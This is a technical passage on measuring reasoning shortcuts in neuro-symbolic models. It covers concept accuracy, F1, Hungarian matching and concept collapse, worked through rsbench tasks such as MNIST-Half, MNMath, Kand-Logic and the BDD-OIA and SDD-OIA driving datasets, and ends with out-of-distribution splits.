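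Reporting both concept accuracy and macro F1 can reveal more than either alone. In MNMath, another rsbench task, a model must decide whether two equations, one with sums and one with products, hold among eight handwritten digits. DPL had a concept accuracy of 0.11 and a macro F1 of 0.03. Guessing evenly among ten equally frequent digits would give 0.10 for both. An extractor that outputs 4 for every image would have an accuracy of 0.10 and a macro F1 of 0.02, because F1 is zero for nine of the ten digits. DPL's scores are closer to this extractor's, which suggests that DPL read most images as one or a few digits. Bortolotti and colleagues chose this task partly because reading every image as the same digit makes both equations true.

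### Raw or decoded concepts

Evaluators usually score the extractor's most probable value for each concept, before applying the rules. But a NeSy predictor can also use its rules to revise those values. It first predicts a label, then searches for the most probable concept vector that the rules allow for that label.

*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) scores both outputs, called raw and structured in the paper. The method adds soft rules to training and decoding. A soft rule lowers the probability of concept vectors that violate it but doesn't exclude them. In the digit-addition experiment, the smaller digit always comes first, and a soft rule penalizes pairs in the opposite order.

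Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. For the first image the extractor gives probability 0.45 to 3 and 0.55 to 5, and for the second it gives 0.55 to 3 and 0.45 to 5. Suppose also that the soft rule multiplies the probability of a pair in the wrong order by 0.37.

| Pair | Sum | Extractor's probability | After the soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (5, 3) | 8 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
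| (3, 3) | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The raw reading is (5, 3), with both digits wrong. With the soft rule applied, the sum 8 has the highest total, 0.31, so the model predicts 8. The more probable pair for that sum is now (3, 5), so the decoded reading has both digits right. The extractor still favours the wrong digit in each image, and the correction comes entirely from the rule that the smaller digit is on the left. When the digits are in order, a predicted sum of 0, 1, 17 or 18 leaves only one possible pair, so for those sums the decoder barely depends on the extractor.

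Averaged over ten seeds, Song and Hoehndorf's method had a concept F1 of 0.498 on the raw output and 0.915 after decoding. They use the raw score as their main measure to avoid crediting the extractor with what the decoder recovered. With decoding, DPL only moved from 0.215 to 0.222 and two other methods lost about 0.01. These results contradict their appendix, which says that decoding greatly improves every method that uses their kind of rule circuit. Most of the improvement in their own method must come from the extra information about the order of the digits rather than from the addition rule. Decoding also lowered the score of an extractor trained with full concept labels, from 0.991 to 0.933.

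The two scores were nearly the same for most methods on a driving task with six concepts. The task's single stop-or-go label does little to narrow down which of the 64 possible concept vectors is true.

The choice between the raw and decoded scores depends on the intended use. Engineers who want to move the extractor to a task with other rules should use the raw score, because the old rules will no longer correct the extractor's outputs. The decoded score is relevant if the rules stay the same and users see the decoded concepts as the explanation of a decision. However, decoded concepts always agree with the predicted label, so users can't tell from them when perception and label disagree.

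Raw scores also need a reference point, such as the score of an extractor trained with full concept labels. On the driving task, that extractor reached an F1 of only 0.456, while the best method without concept labels reached 0.362. Much of the gap between 0.362 and a perfect score of 1 therefore has a cause other than missing concept supervision.

Ordinary neural networks have no concept output to score, so rsbench tests them with TCAV, which trains a linear classifier for each concept on the network's internal activations. The classifier gives a direction in activation space, and rsbench counts the concept as present if a small step in that direction raises the network's output. Bortolotti and colleagues caution that TCAV can be wrong about what the network has learned, even when the classifiers do well on held-out data. A low concept F1 for such a network may therefore reflect a failure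 of TCAV.

### Concepts without names

All these scores require knowing which concept each output represents. In a NeSy predictor, this is set by the rules, which use one output as "red light" and another as "pedestrian". When a model learns its last layer without concept labels, the order of its concepts is arbitrary, as with SATNet's internal variables.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, match outputs to names before scoring them:

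1. On the test data, compute the correlation between every true concept value and every predicted one.
2. Use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal one-to-one assignment, to find the pairing with the highest total correlation.
3. Rename the values accordingly and compute accuracy and F1 as usual.

On the MNIST-Half shortcut, this procedure pairs the true 3 with the output "2" and the true 2 with the output "3". The extractor also outputs "3" for the 4s, but that output correlates more strongly with the true 2 (0.75) than with the true 4 (0.49). The true 4 is therefore paired with the output "4", which the extractor never uses. Concept accuracy rises from 50% to 87.5% and macro F1 from 0.4 to 0.76, because swapping 2 and 3 no longer counts as an error. The 4s are still counted as wrong because the extractor gives them the same output as the 2s.

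Concept accuracy computed after matching ignores one-to-one renaming. An extractor that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 scores 0% before matching and 100% after it. Bortolotti and colleagues' definition of intended semantics likewise allows concepts to be reordered and individually changed in reversible ways, such as negation, provided that the last layer undoes these changes. The model then gives the same labels as the true concepts and rules would, including on new combinations of concepts.

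They use the same pairing to score the learned rules. They reorder the true concepts to match the model's naming, feed them directly into the last layer and compute the F1 of the resulting labels, written F1(β). This removes perception errors from the test. They check all 100 pairs for the digit tasks, but sample 100 combinations for a task with three-dimensional scenes, which has far too many to check in full.

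On ordinary digit addition, a CBM without concept labels scored 0.99 on concepts and 1.00 on rules, so matching recovered the names almost perfectly. When the label was only whether the sum is odd or even, Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns its rules as a truth table, had a label F1 of 0.94 but a matched concept F1 of 0.07. An extractor that used just two outputs, one for even digits and one for odd, would also score 0.07, because matching can give each output the name of only one digit. Those two digits would each have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2, hence an F1 of 0.33, and the other eight would score 0. F1(β) was 0.52, about as good as guessing between odd and even, although the learned layer worked well with its own two-valued input.

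A high matched score is good evidence that the extractor distinguishes the concepts. A low one is harder to interpret, because a one-to-one pairing can't describe an output that responds to both pedestrians and red lights. The pairing can be recovered exactly only if each output depends on a single true concept. The procedure also selects the most favourable pairing on the same data it scores, which can inflate results on small test sets.

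Matching is the wrong choice when the rules are fixed, because fixed rules cannot be rewritten to fit renamed concepts. The MNIST-Half extractor has a matched F1 of 0.76 but still gets new sums such as 3 + 4 wrong.

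## What does concept collapse measure, and which errors does it miss?

Concept collapse, written Cls(C), measures how much an extractor merges distinct concept values. Bortolotti and colleagues introduced it with rsbench. It is a score between 0 and 1 based on the empty columns in the extractor's confusion matrix. For example, one of the MNIST-Half shortcuts reads every 4 as a 3, which leaves the column for 4 empty.

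Merging matters because it loses information. Renaming an extractor's outputs can fix a consistent swap of 2 and 3, but it can't separate 2s from 4s if the extractor outputs "3" for both.

### Computing the score

$$\mathrm{Cls}(C) = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

- *p* is the number of distinct values that the extractor predicts at least once on the test set. In the confusion matrix, this is the number of columns that aren't empty.
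- *m* is the number of distinct values that occur in the test set as a true value, a prediction or both. This is the number of rows, and also of columns, in the matrix.

Therefore, *m* − *p* is the number of true values that the extractor never predicts, and collapse is that number divided by *m*.

For yes-or-no concepts, the default in rsbench is to compare whole concept vectors. The calculation for the driving model that reports pedestrians as red lights goes as follows:

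1. Take the extractor's most probable concept vector for each test image.
2. Read each vector as a binary number. With the pedestrian first and the red light second, (0, 0) becomes 0, (0, 1) becomes 1, (1, 0) becomes 2 and (1, 1) becomes 3.
3. List the distinct numbers. If all four combinations occur in the test set, the true values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The model predicts only 0 and 1.
4. With *p* = 2 and *m* = 4, collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

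The conversion only gives each vector a unique name, so it makes no difference which numbers are close together.

Digits need no conversion. The table shows the calculation for three MNIST-Half shortcuts, all of which classify 0 and 1 correctly. The second and third require an extractor with ten outputs.

| 2, 3 and 4 read as | Values predicted | *p* | Values true or predicted | *m* | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
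| 3, 2 and 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 0 to 4 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0, 5 and 6 | 0, 1, 5, 6 | 4 | 0 to 6 | 7 | 0.43 |
| 5, 0 and 1 | 0, 1, 5 | 3 | 0 to 5 | 6 | 0.50 |

All three extractors have a concept accuracy of 50%, so collapse distinguishes errors that accuracy does not. But the first two merge the same number of digits, since each uses four outputs for five digits. The first merges 2 with 4, and the second merges 2 with 0. The second has higher collapse because it reads 3 and 4 as 5 and 6, which never occur as true digits in this task. This adds two values to *m* and leaves the outputs "3" and "4" unused.

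On a test set with only the digits 0 to 4, an extractor that read them as 5 to 9, in order, would have a collapse of 1 − 5/10 = 0.5 without merging any digits. The score isolates merging only if every value the extractor outputs also occurs as a true value, as in a test set with all ten digits.

### Swaps, rotations and inverted bits

If every true value appears at least once among the extractor's predictions on the test set, *p* equals *m* and collapse is 0, even if every prediction is wrong. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge this in their overview, using the example of an extractor that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0.

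Swaps are the simplest case, but *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* also describes longer cycles, in which each of several values is read as the next and the last as the first, and rotations, which can occur under modular arithmetic. Suppose the label is the difference between two digits modulo 10, so that 2 − 5 gives 7. An extractor that reads every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0, gets every difference right because both digits shift by the same amount. Its concept accuracy is 0% and its collapse is 0.

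The exclusive-or task has the same problem. Inverting all four bits changes a vector with one 1 into a vector with three, and vice versa, so an odd number of 1s stays odd and the label doesn't change. All 16 possible vectors still occur among the predictions, although every bit is wrong. In the rsbench experiment on this task, DPL had an average collapse of 0.01 but got only about half of the bits right.

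### The effect of a single prediction

A column counts as used if it contains even one prediction. The first MNIST-Half shortcut in the table has a collapse of 0.2 because it never outputs "4". If it reads just one 4 correctly, *p* rises to 5 and collapse falls to 0, even if it reads thousands of other 4s as 3s. Misreading one 0 as a 4 has the same effect. Reading one image as a 7 also lowers collapse, to 1 − 5/6 = 0.17, although it only adds an error.

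The score therefore depends on the size of the test set. Suppose the extractor outputs "4" for one in every 1,000 images of a 4 and never for an image of another digit.

| Images of a 4 in the test set | Chance that collapse is 0 instead of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Measured collapse also depends on which examples the test set contains. On a test set with only the pairs 0 + 0 and 0 + 1, all the MNIST-Half shortcuts have zero collapse, because they differ from the intended solution only on the digits 2, 3 and 4.

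A graded version could account for how often the extractor predicts each value, but later papers have kept the original formula. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), which tests a way to prevent shortcuts, follows rsbench in its choice of metrics. The August 2026 version of the overview by Marconato and colleagues repeats the 2024 definition and offers no graded alternative. For digits, a simple remedy would be to count a value as used only if it makes up at least 1% of the predictions. This would not work for long concept vectors, since even a correct vector may occur only once in a test set.

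### One score for all concepts or one for each

The driving model's collapse is 0.5 when calculated on whole concept vectors. When calculated separately for each concept, it is 0.5 for the pedestrian, which the model never predicts, and 0 for the red light, so the average is 0.25. The gap between the two methods grows with the number of concepts. Suppose a test set contains every combination of 21 yes-or-no concepts, and an extractor gets everything right except that it never predicts a pedestrian. Its collapse is still 0.5 on whole vectors, but the average of the 21 separate scores is only about 0.02.

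Collapse computed on whole vectors can also be high when nothing has merged. Suppose every test image shows either a green light or a red light, never both. The true vectors, with green listed first, are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose also that an extractor reads the red light correctly but inverts the green one, so it predicts (0, 0) and (1, 1). It still distinguishes the two kinds of image, but *p* is 2 and *m* is 4, so collapse is 0.5. With 21 concepts there are about two million possible vectors. A test set of a few thousand images can contain only a tiny fraction of them, so a wrong prediction will often be a vector that never occurs in the annotations.

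For Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, Bortolotti and colleagues encode each figure's shape and colour together. Three shapes and three colours give nine possible values. If an extractor merges two of the shapes and two of the colours, it uses four of the nine values and has a collapse of 0.56. If shape and colour are scored separately, the same extractor has a collapse of 0.33 on each. The rsbench code offers both calculations, and for the driving tasks it can also score each action's concepts separately. Published collapse scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same encoding and on similar test data.

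### DPL's low collapse on MNMath

On MNMath, the task with two equations and eight handwritten digits, DPL's low collapse is hard to explain. Its concept accuracy of 0.11 and macro F1 of 0.03 suggest that it read most images as one or a few digits. An extractor that reads every image as the same digit has a collapse of 0.9 on a test set with all ten digits. An ordinary neural network came close, with 0.80, but DPL averaged only 0.01 over five seeds. Bortolotti and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy.

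If the collapse score is correct, DPL output nearly every digit at least once. It must also have read different images of the same digit differently, rather than renaming the digits consistently, because its accuracy was more than three times its macro F1. When an extractor reads all images of a digit alike and uses all ten outputs, its macro F1 is 0.1 times the number of digits it gets right, and its accuracy is about the same.

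Stray predictions could explain all three numbers. The test set has 2,400 images, from 300 inputs of eight digits each. An extractor that classifies 2,391 of them as 4 and predicts each of the other nine digits once has an accuracy of about 0.10, a macro F1 of about 0.02 and a collapse of 0. With the 1% threshold, its collapse would be 0.9.

Training also pushed DPL to output other digits, because an extractor that reads every image as 4 gets the label wrong whenever an equation is false. The data almost certainly included false equations, since otherwise a model could have reached perfect label accuracy by always answering "true", and DPL reached only 0.80. Reading every image as 4 is therefore not a perfect solution to the task, contrary to what Bortolotti and colleagues suggest.

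This explanation is only a reconstruction, and an error in the published table or a different calculation for DPL could also explain the result. DPL's confusion matrix for this task would settle the question.

### What high and low scores indicate

If collapse is above 0, the extractor never predicts at least one value that occurs in the test set, so it misreads every instance of that value. Each value that it never predicts has an F1 of 0, so macro F1, the average over all *m* values, can be at most 1 − Cls(C).

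Deep Symbolic Learning had a collapse of 0.80 on the odd-or-even task, which confirms that it used only about two of the ten digits. Using so few digits limits macro F1 to 0.20, and its concept F1 was 0.07. In their 2025 study of models that learn their own rules, Bortolotti and colleagues interpret such scores as a sign of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest solution that fits.

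Confusion matrices showed the same behaviour before the score existed. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues found that DPL and LTN used only three digits on MNIST-EvenOdd, another addition task with missing pairs. With all ten digits in the test set, this corresponds to a collapse of 0.7.

High collapse can result from a shortcut or from failed training. For example, a network that outputs 0 for every image because its training failed also has a collapse of 0.9. If the labels are accurate and collapse is high, the model has found a shortcut that merges values. The confusion matrix is still needed to identify which values it merges.

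Low collapse means only that the extractor predicts most of the true values at least once, and it does not guarantee any minimum concept accuracy. The table compares collapse with concept F1 in experiments from *Right for the Right Reasons* (the LTN rows) and from Bortolotti and colleagues (the last two rows).

| Task | Model | Collapse | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | LTN with entropy term | 0.08 | 0.55 |
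| MNIST-EvenOdd | LTN with entropy and reconstruction terms | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | LTN with prototypes | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Odd or even sum | SENN | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Odd or even sum | DPL | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The entropy term rewards a model for spreading its predictions evenly over all the digits. This directly counters collapse but gives no information about which digit is which, and LTN's concept F1 remained at 0.55. Prototypes, which are reference points computed from labelled examples (here, one image of each digit), lowered collapse only slightly further, from 0.08 to 0.00, but raised F1 to 0.95. The reconstruction term rewards concepts from which a second network can redraw the image. It came with higher collapse and slightly higher F1, although the difference in F1 is well within the variation between runs.

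SENN, a network that learns concepts without annotations or given rules, had almost no collapse on the odd-or-even task. But its concept F1, computed after matching outputs to digits, was only slightly higher than DPL's.

The same gap appears on real dashcam images. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, prototypes reduced DPL's collapse from 0.82 to 0.35, but its concept F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. Someone who saw only the collapse scores would greatly overestimate the improvement.

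Marconato and colleagues list the need for concept annotations as a major drawback of collapse, accuracy and F1. However, the formula for collapse requires only the set of true values that occur in the test set. An evaluator who knows that a test set contains all ten digits can compute the score by counting the distinct predictions, without labelling any images.

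## Which test tasks are built to expose shortcuts?

Accuracy, F1 and collapse can reveal a shortcut only on a task that has one. A useful test task meets four conditions:

- A program can apply its rules.
- Its test inputs have concept annotations.
- There is a proof that at least one wrong concept map gets every training label right.
- The evaluator can choose which concept combinations occur in training and which occur only in the test data.

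Popular datasets tend to fail at least one of these. The bird photographs in CUB200 come without rules. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes for testing visual question answering, and its variant CLEVR-HANS typically give models full concept labels. A model trained on those labels is unlikely to learn wrong concepts, so its results don't show what it would have learned from the final labels alone. An evaluator could withhold the concept labels, but would still have to prove that the rules permit a shortcut.

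The rsbench suite contains eight tasks that were chosen or built with these conditions in mind. It supplies their rules as Python code and in DIMACS CNF, a standard text format for logic solvers. Five tasks are older than the suite. MNIST-EvenOdd and CLE4EVR come from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), and the 2023 paper that formally defined shortcuts used BDD-OIA, an existing driving dataset. MNIST-Half and Kand-Logic come from *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024), which trains several extractors to disagree and treats their disagreement as a sign of a possible shortcut. MNMath, MNLogic and SDD-OIA were new in rsbench.

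| Task | Training | Validation | Test | OOD test | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 2,940 | 840 | 420 | 1,080 | no |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 6,720 | 1,920 | 960 | 5,040 | no |
| MNMath | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 200 | yes |
| MNLogic | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 300 | yes |
| Kand-Logic | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none supplied | yes |
| CLE4EVR | user's choice | user's choice | user's choice | user's choice | yes |
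| BDD-OIA | 16,082 | 2,270 | 4,572 | none | no |
| SDD-OIA | 6,820 | 1,464 | 1,464 | 1,000 | yes |

The sizes for MNMath and MNLogic are those used in the rsbench experiments, but users can produce more examples with a generator, a program that reads a short configuration file. In this file, the user names the concepts, writes the rule and lists the combinations that may occur in training. For the digit and shape tasks, the generator then samples combinations, computes each label from the rule and assembles matching images.

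### Digit sums with missing pairs

Each input in MNIST-Half is an image of two handwritten digits side by side. The concepts are the digit values, and the label is their sum. The four training pairs use only the digits 0 to 4. One of the shortcuts worked out earlier maps 2 to 3, 3 to 2 and 4 to 3.

Song and Hoehndorf use a larger version with 30,000 training pairs, about ten times as many as in rsbench. They also include the pairs in reverse order, such as 3 + 2 as well as 2 + 3, which makes seven ordered pairs. The other 18 of the 25 possible pairs form the OOD test. Neither change removes a shortcut for an extractor that reads both positions the same way, because a reversed pair has the same sum and adds no new equation.

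MNIST-EvenOdd has the same kind of input, concepts and label, but uses all ten digits. Each training pair contains either two even digits or two odd ones, and the training set includes only some of these pairs. The split suits continual learning because a model can learn the even digits first and the odd ones later.

Suppose the training pairs include 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. An extractor can read 0 as 3, 4 as 7, 6 as 3 and 8 as 5 and still get these sums right, as 3 + 3, 7 + 3 and 7 + 5. All four digits are wrong, and 0 and 6 are both read as 3. A double such as 4 + 4 = 8 would rule this out by forcing the extractor to read 4 correctly. The new pair 0 + 4 would also rule it out, because this extractor reads it as 3 + 7, which gives 10 instead of 4.

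### Equations and logical formulas

MNMath extends digit addition to systems of equations. The input is a row of digits, the concepts are their values, and the label lists the results of the equations. In a four-digit example from Bortolotti and colleagues, the first equation doubles the first digit and adds the second, and the other equation adds the third and fourth digits. For the digits 2, 2, 3 and 4, the label is (6, 7).

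An extractor that swaps 3 and 4 gets this label right, because 4 + 3 is also 7. The shortcut works only if neither 3 nor 4 appears in the first equation. If the first two digits were 3 and 4, the correct result would be 2 × 3 + 4 = 10, but the swapped reading would give 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. The generator lets users change the number of equations, the digits in each and the operations, so they can add or remove cases that expose the shortcut.

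The rsbench experiments used a version in which the label indicates only whether each of two equations is true. As explained earlier, reading every digit as 4 does not solve this version perfectly if the data contain false equations. The data must contain some, because the generator stops with an error if the sampled labels are all true or all false.

In MNLogic, the input is a row of handwritten zeros and ones, the concepts are the corresponding bits, and the label is the truth value of a logical formula. By default, the formula is the exclusive-or (XOR) of all the bits. Users can also write their own formula or have a script generate a random one, which is true only when all of its clauses, such as "A or not B", are true.

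The XOR of two bits is true if they differ. An extractor that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which has the same label. With three bits, inverting all of them changes the label, so this shortcut fails. But if each position has its own network, as in the rsbench experiments on this task, the extractor can invert two positions and read the third correctly without changing the label. Whether a shortcut exists can therefore depend on the architecture as well as the formula and the data.

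Song and Hoehndorf's version has three bits, and its label is true if A and B are both 1 or if D is 0. Swapping A and B therefore never changes the label. Three favoured combinations make up 80 per cent of the training data, and the others make up the rest. The OOD test uses combinations outside the favoured three, so it tests rare combinations rather than new ones. Song and Hoehndorf also count seven remaining combinations, but three bits have only eight combinations, so there should be five.

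### Coloured shapes and three-dimensional scenes

Each Kand-Logic input contains three small figures inspired by Wassily Kandinsky's paintings, with three objects in each. The concepts are each object's shape (square, triangle or circle) and colour (red, blue or yellow), which makes 18 per input. Each figure has one of three colour types: all objects the same, exactly two the same, or all different. Shape types are defined the same way. The label is positive if all three figures have the same colour type or the same shape type.

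For example, a figure with a red square, a red circle and a blue triangle has two objects of the same colour and three different shapes. Suppose an extractor swaps the two properties, reading red as "square", yellow as "circle" and blue as "triangle", and each shape as the corresponding colour. It finds two objects of the same shape and three different colours. Since the rule treats colour and shape alike, the label doesn't change.

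The rule also depends only on whether objects match, so an extractor can consistently rename the colours or the shapes. There are six ways to name three colours, six ways to name three shapes, and two ways to choose which property is colour and which is shape, giving 72 readings that always preserve the label. Only one is correct, and no amount of additional data would identify it.

CLE4EVR uses rendered three-dimensional scenes with a variable number of objects. The concepts are each object's shape, colour, material and size, with up to ten shapes and ten colours. By default, the label is positive if at least two objects share both shape and colour. Objects may partly hide one another, which makes the concepts harder to identify even without a shortcut.

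In one shortcut, the extractor describes blue cones as red pyramids and red pyramids as blue cones. Two objects match after this swap if and only if they matched before it. Worse errors are possible when some combinations of objects are missing from the training images. If no training image contains both a pink ring and a grey sphere, the extractor can give them the same description without creating a false match in training.

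Bortolotti and colleagues state that when all colours and shapes occur in training, the only remaining shortcuts assign one object's properties to another object. This can't be right for the default rule as they describe it. Complete data prevent an extractor from merging kinds of object, but it can still rename them, for example by swapping red and blue throughout, which preserves every match.

### Real dashcam images

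BDD-OIA is the only task in rsbench with real photographs. Its images come from BDD-100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos assembled at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2020, Yiran Xu and colleagues selected frames of complicated scenes in which several actions were possible. Annotators marked which of four actions (go forward, stop, turn left, turn right) were correct and which of 21 yes-or-no concepts applied.

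Three of the concepts are reasons to go forward, six are reasons to stop, and left and right turns have six each, such as a free lane or a solid line on that side. The rules permit going forward if there is a green light, moving traffic to follow or a clear road. They require stopping for a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle, and they don't allow stopping and going forward together. Because a pedestrian and a red light both lead to "stop", a model can report one as the other, as in the driving example at the start.

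BDD-OIA is more convincing than a task with deleted digit pairs because nobody designed its rules to create shortcuts. But its set of 22,924 images is fixed, so researchers can't add a new scene to test, such as one with a pedestrian at a green light. They can only leave images out or sort them into different groups, and some combinations may be too rare to fill a group.

Even single concepts may be too rare to score reliably. The table of concept counts in the rsbench paper lists 163 images with a pedestrian. If that count is correct and the split is proportional, the test set has about 33 of them, and the concept F1 for pedestrians depends heavily on a few images. But the same table lists 5,255 images with a rider and only 233 with a car, which is implausible for dashcam footage, so some of the counts may be listed under the wrong concepts.

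A more basic problem is whether the annotations meet the conditions that a proof of shortcuts usually assumes, which are that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. Marconato and colleagues state in their overview that BDD-OIA meets both conditions. But Bortolotti and colleagues' shortcut-counting tool, which requires these same conditions, covers every rsbench task except BDD-OIA.

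### Auditing the driving annotations

Song and Hoehndorf's work on BDD-OIA supports the more cautious view. Their method needs rules about how concepts go together, so they tested candidate rules against the annotations. They found no rules for the 21 concepts that the test annotations supported. They kept the 21-concept version only as a baseline without such rules and built a smaller version, BDD-OIA-6c, for their main experiments.

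BDD-OIA-6c has six concepts: red light, green light, pedestrian, rider, vehicle ahead and clear path. Song and Hoehndorf derived them from the original 21 by joining annotations with "or", so a new concept is present if any of its source annotations is. Stop signs and lane markings no longer have their own concepts. The label no longer includes the two turning actions, only stop or go. The car may go if there is a green light or a clear path, and no red light, pedestrian, rider or vehicle ahead. Otherwise it must stop.

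The audit had two parts:

1. Annotations had to violate each proposed traffic rule in fewer than 5% of cases.
2. The action derived from the six concepts had to match the dataset's own action label on at least 95% of the test images.

Agreement in the second check was 97.1%. For the remaining 2.9%, about 130 of the 4,572 test images, a predictor that reproduced all six annotations would still be marked wrong on the action. In the digit tasks, by contrast, correct concepts always give the correct label.

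Passing the audit shows that the annotations are mostly consistent with the rules and the actions, but not that they match the images. If an annotator overlooked a pedestrian and also marked the scene as "go", the audit would miss the error because the two annotations agree. Song and Hoehndorf also used test annotations to decide which rules to keep. This gives their method a little more information than action labels alone, though probably too little to affect the results much.

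The audited rule still permits severe shortcuts. Only three of the 64 possible concept vectors lead to "go": those with only a green light, only a clear path, or only those two. The other 61 lead to "stop", including the one with no concepts present. An extractor could therefore report a clear path for every "go" image and nothing for every "stop" image. It would predict the correct action whenever the label follows the rule, without ever reporting a red light, a pedestrian, a rider or a vehicle.

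A low concept score on BDD-OIA-6c can have causes other than a shortcut, though. Song and Hoehndorf trained not on the photographs but on 2,048 numbers per image that another network had computed in advance. If those numbers omit most of the information about riders, no training method can recover it. This may be one reason even their extractor trained with full concept labels scored poorly.

### Why SDD-OIA is synthetic

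Bortolotti and colleagues created SDD-OIA to test driving models in situations that BDD-OIA can't provide. It has the same four actions, the same 21 concepts and, by default, the same rules. The images are traffic scenes rendered in Blender, a program for three-dimensional graphics. The generator works backwards from the action:

1. It draws an action label, with all labels equally likely.
2. It draws a concept vector for which the rules give that label.
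3. It chooses specific objects and places them on a grid that represents a crossroads.
4. It renders the scene from the car's position, with the objects placed so that the camera can see every concept that is present.

This order guarantees that the image shows the true concepts and that the concepts determine the action, so SDD-OIA meets the conditions that BDD-OIA may not meet. Users can also choose which combinations a model sees in training. In the rsbench experiments, the out-of-distribution (OOD) test kept the concepts but switched to the rules for an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency.

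This control makes SDD-OIA less realistic than BDD-100K. Its scenes use simple, freely available models of cars, trees and traffic lights, whereas BDD-100K covers many places, times of day and driving conditions. Its actions are also equally frequent, unlike those on real roads. No annotator makes mistakes, so wrong annotations can't explain a low concept score on SDD-OIA, but a high score is weak evidence that a model would recognize pedestrians in real traffic.

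### How representative are these tasks?

A sceptic could object that we can't learn much from these tasks about how often a company or hospital would run into shortcuts with its own data, because the tasks were built to have them. MNIST-Half, for example, has shortcuts because its designers left out most digit pairs, including 0 + 2.

Marconato and colleagues partly accept this. They write that how often shortcuts occur in real applications is hard to gauge, and that a model does not have to learn a shortcut just because a rule permits one. But they reply that predictors trained under standard conditions have repeatedly learned shortcuts, and they cite about ten papers from 2018 to 2024, including one on drug discovery.

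The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. It includes SATNet, which doesn't fit the definition of a shortcut. It also includes both the rsbench paper and several studies that supplied its tasks. These papers show that shortcuts occur under ordinary training on susceptible tasks, but not what proportion of tasks are susceptible. Estimating that proportion would require a sample of NeSy applications chosen without regard to shortcuts.

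The ambiguity in the driving tasks comes from the "or" in their traffic rules, rather than from a designer's choice to leave out digit pairs, as in MNIST-Half. Bortolotti and colleagues note that most logical formulas give the same result for several combinations of inputs. This is true of any safety rule that lists several reasons for the same action, and more data of the same kind won't remove the ambiguity. The driving tasks are therefore a better guide to practice than MNIST-Half, even though SDD-OIA's images are artificial.

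Small, harmless-looking choices in the data can also allow shortcuts. In Song and Hoehndorf's version of ordinary digit addition, the smaller digit always comes first, which leaves out 45 of the 100 ordered pairs. SPL, another framework based on probabilistic logic, got 98.5% of the sums right, but its concept F1 was only 0.21. The sum alone doesn't determine which digit is in which position. Song and Hoehndorf chose the ordering to suit the rule they wanted to test, but a dataset could easily end up with such an ordering by accident.

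The test tasks may be easier than real applications in one respect. Marconato and colleagues point out that the true concepts fully determine the labels in every rsbench task, which is not always the case in practice. Suppose a human driver stops at a flooded road and the model has no concept for flooding. If the model predicted the correct concepts, the rules would give "go", and training would penalize it for the wrong action. It could avoid the penalty by reporting a red light. Training would then favour the wrong concept over the right one, whereas in the rsbench tasks both can fit the labels equally well.

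## What do out-of-distribution splits add?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) split is test data that differs from the training data in a way the evaluator has chosen. A model that learned a shortcut may predict wrong labels on this data, so the evaluator can expose the shortcut by measuring label accuracy, which doesn't require concept annotations.

A shortcut α has to satisfy β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) only for the training data and the original rule β. An evaluator can break this equation by changing the data or the rule.

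- **New combinations, same rules:** the evaluator tests combinations that training left out. Nothing in training forced the equation to hold for them.
- **Same concepts, new rules:** the evaluator replaces β with a different rule. Training never required the predicted and true concepts to agree under that rule.

An out-of-distribution split can change the inputs or the task. In either case, a wrong concept that used to lead to the right label can now lead to a wrong one. Marconato and colleagues mention both kinds of change in their 2023 paper. A shortcut learned on sums of a few digits fails on sums of other digits, and it also fails when the task changes from addition to multiplication.

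Whether a split should test a new rule or new combinations of concepts depends on where the shortcut comes from. Only a new rule can reveal that the driving model reports pedestrians as red lights, because training already covers every combination of the two. The shortcuts in MNIST-Half depend on digit pairs being missing from training, so testing on those pairs reveals them.

A new rule works less well as a test on MNIST-Half. Suppose an extractor reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, and the evaluator asks for the products of the four training pairs. The extractor gets 0 × 0, 0 × 1 and 2 × 3 right, the last because it reads 2 × 3 as 3 × 2, which has the same product. It fails only on 2 × 4, which it reads as 3 × 3.

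### Eighteen new pairs in MNIST-Half

Training covers seven of the 25 ordered pairs and leaves out 18. The rsbench test sets have 420 in-distribution and 1,080 out-of-distribution examples, which is consistent with 60 examples of each pair.

The extractor above reads every 2 as one too high and every 3 or 4 as one too low. In training, a 2 always appears with a 3 or a 4, so the two errors cancel, but they almost never cancel in the new pairs.

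| New pairs | Ordered pairs | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 or 1 with 2 | 4 | +1 |
| 0 or 1 with 3 or 4 | 8 | −1 |
| 2 + 2 | 1 | +2 |
| 3 or 4 with 3 or 4 | 4 | −2 |

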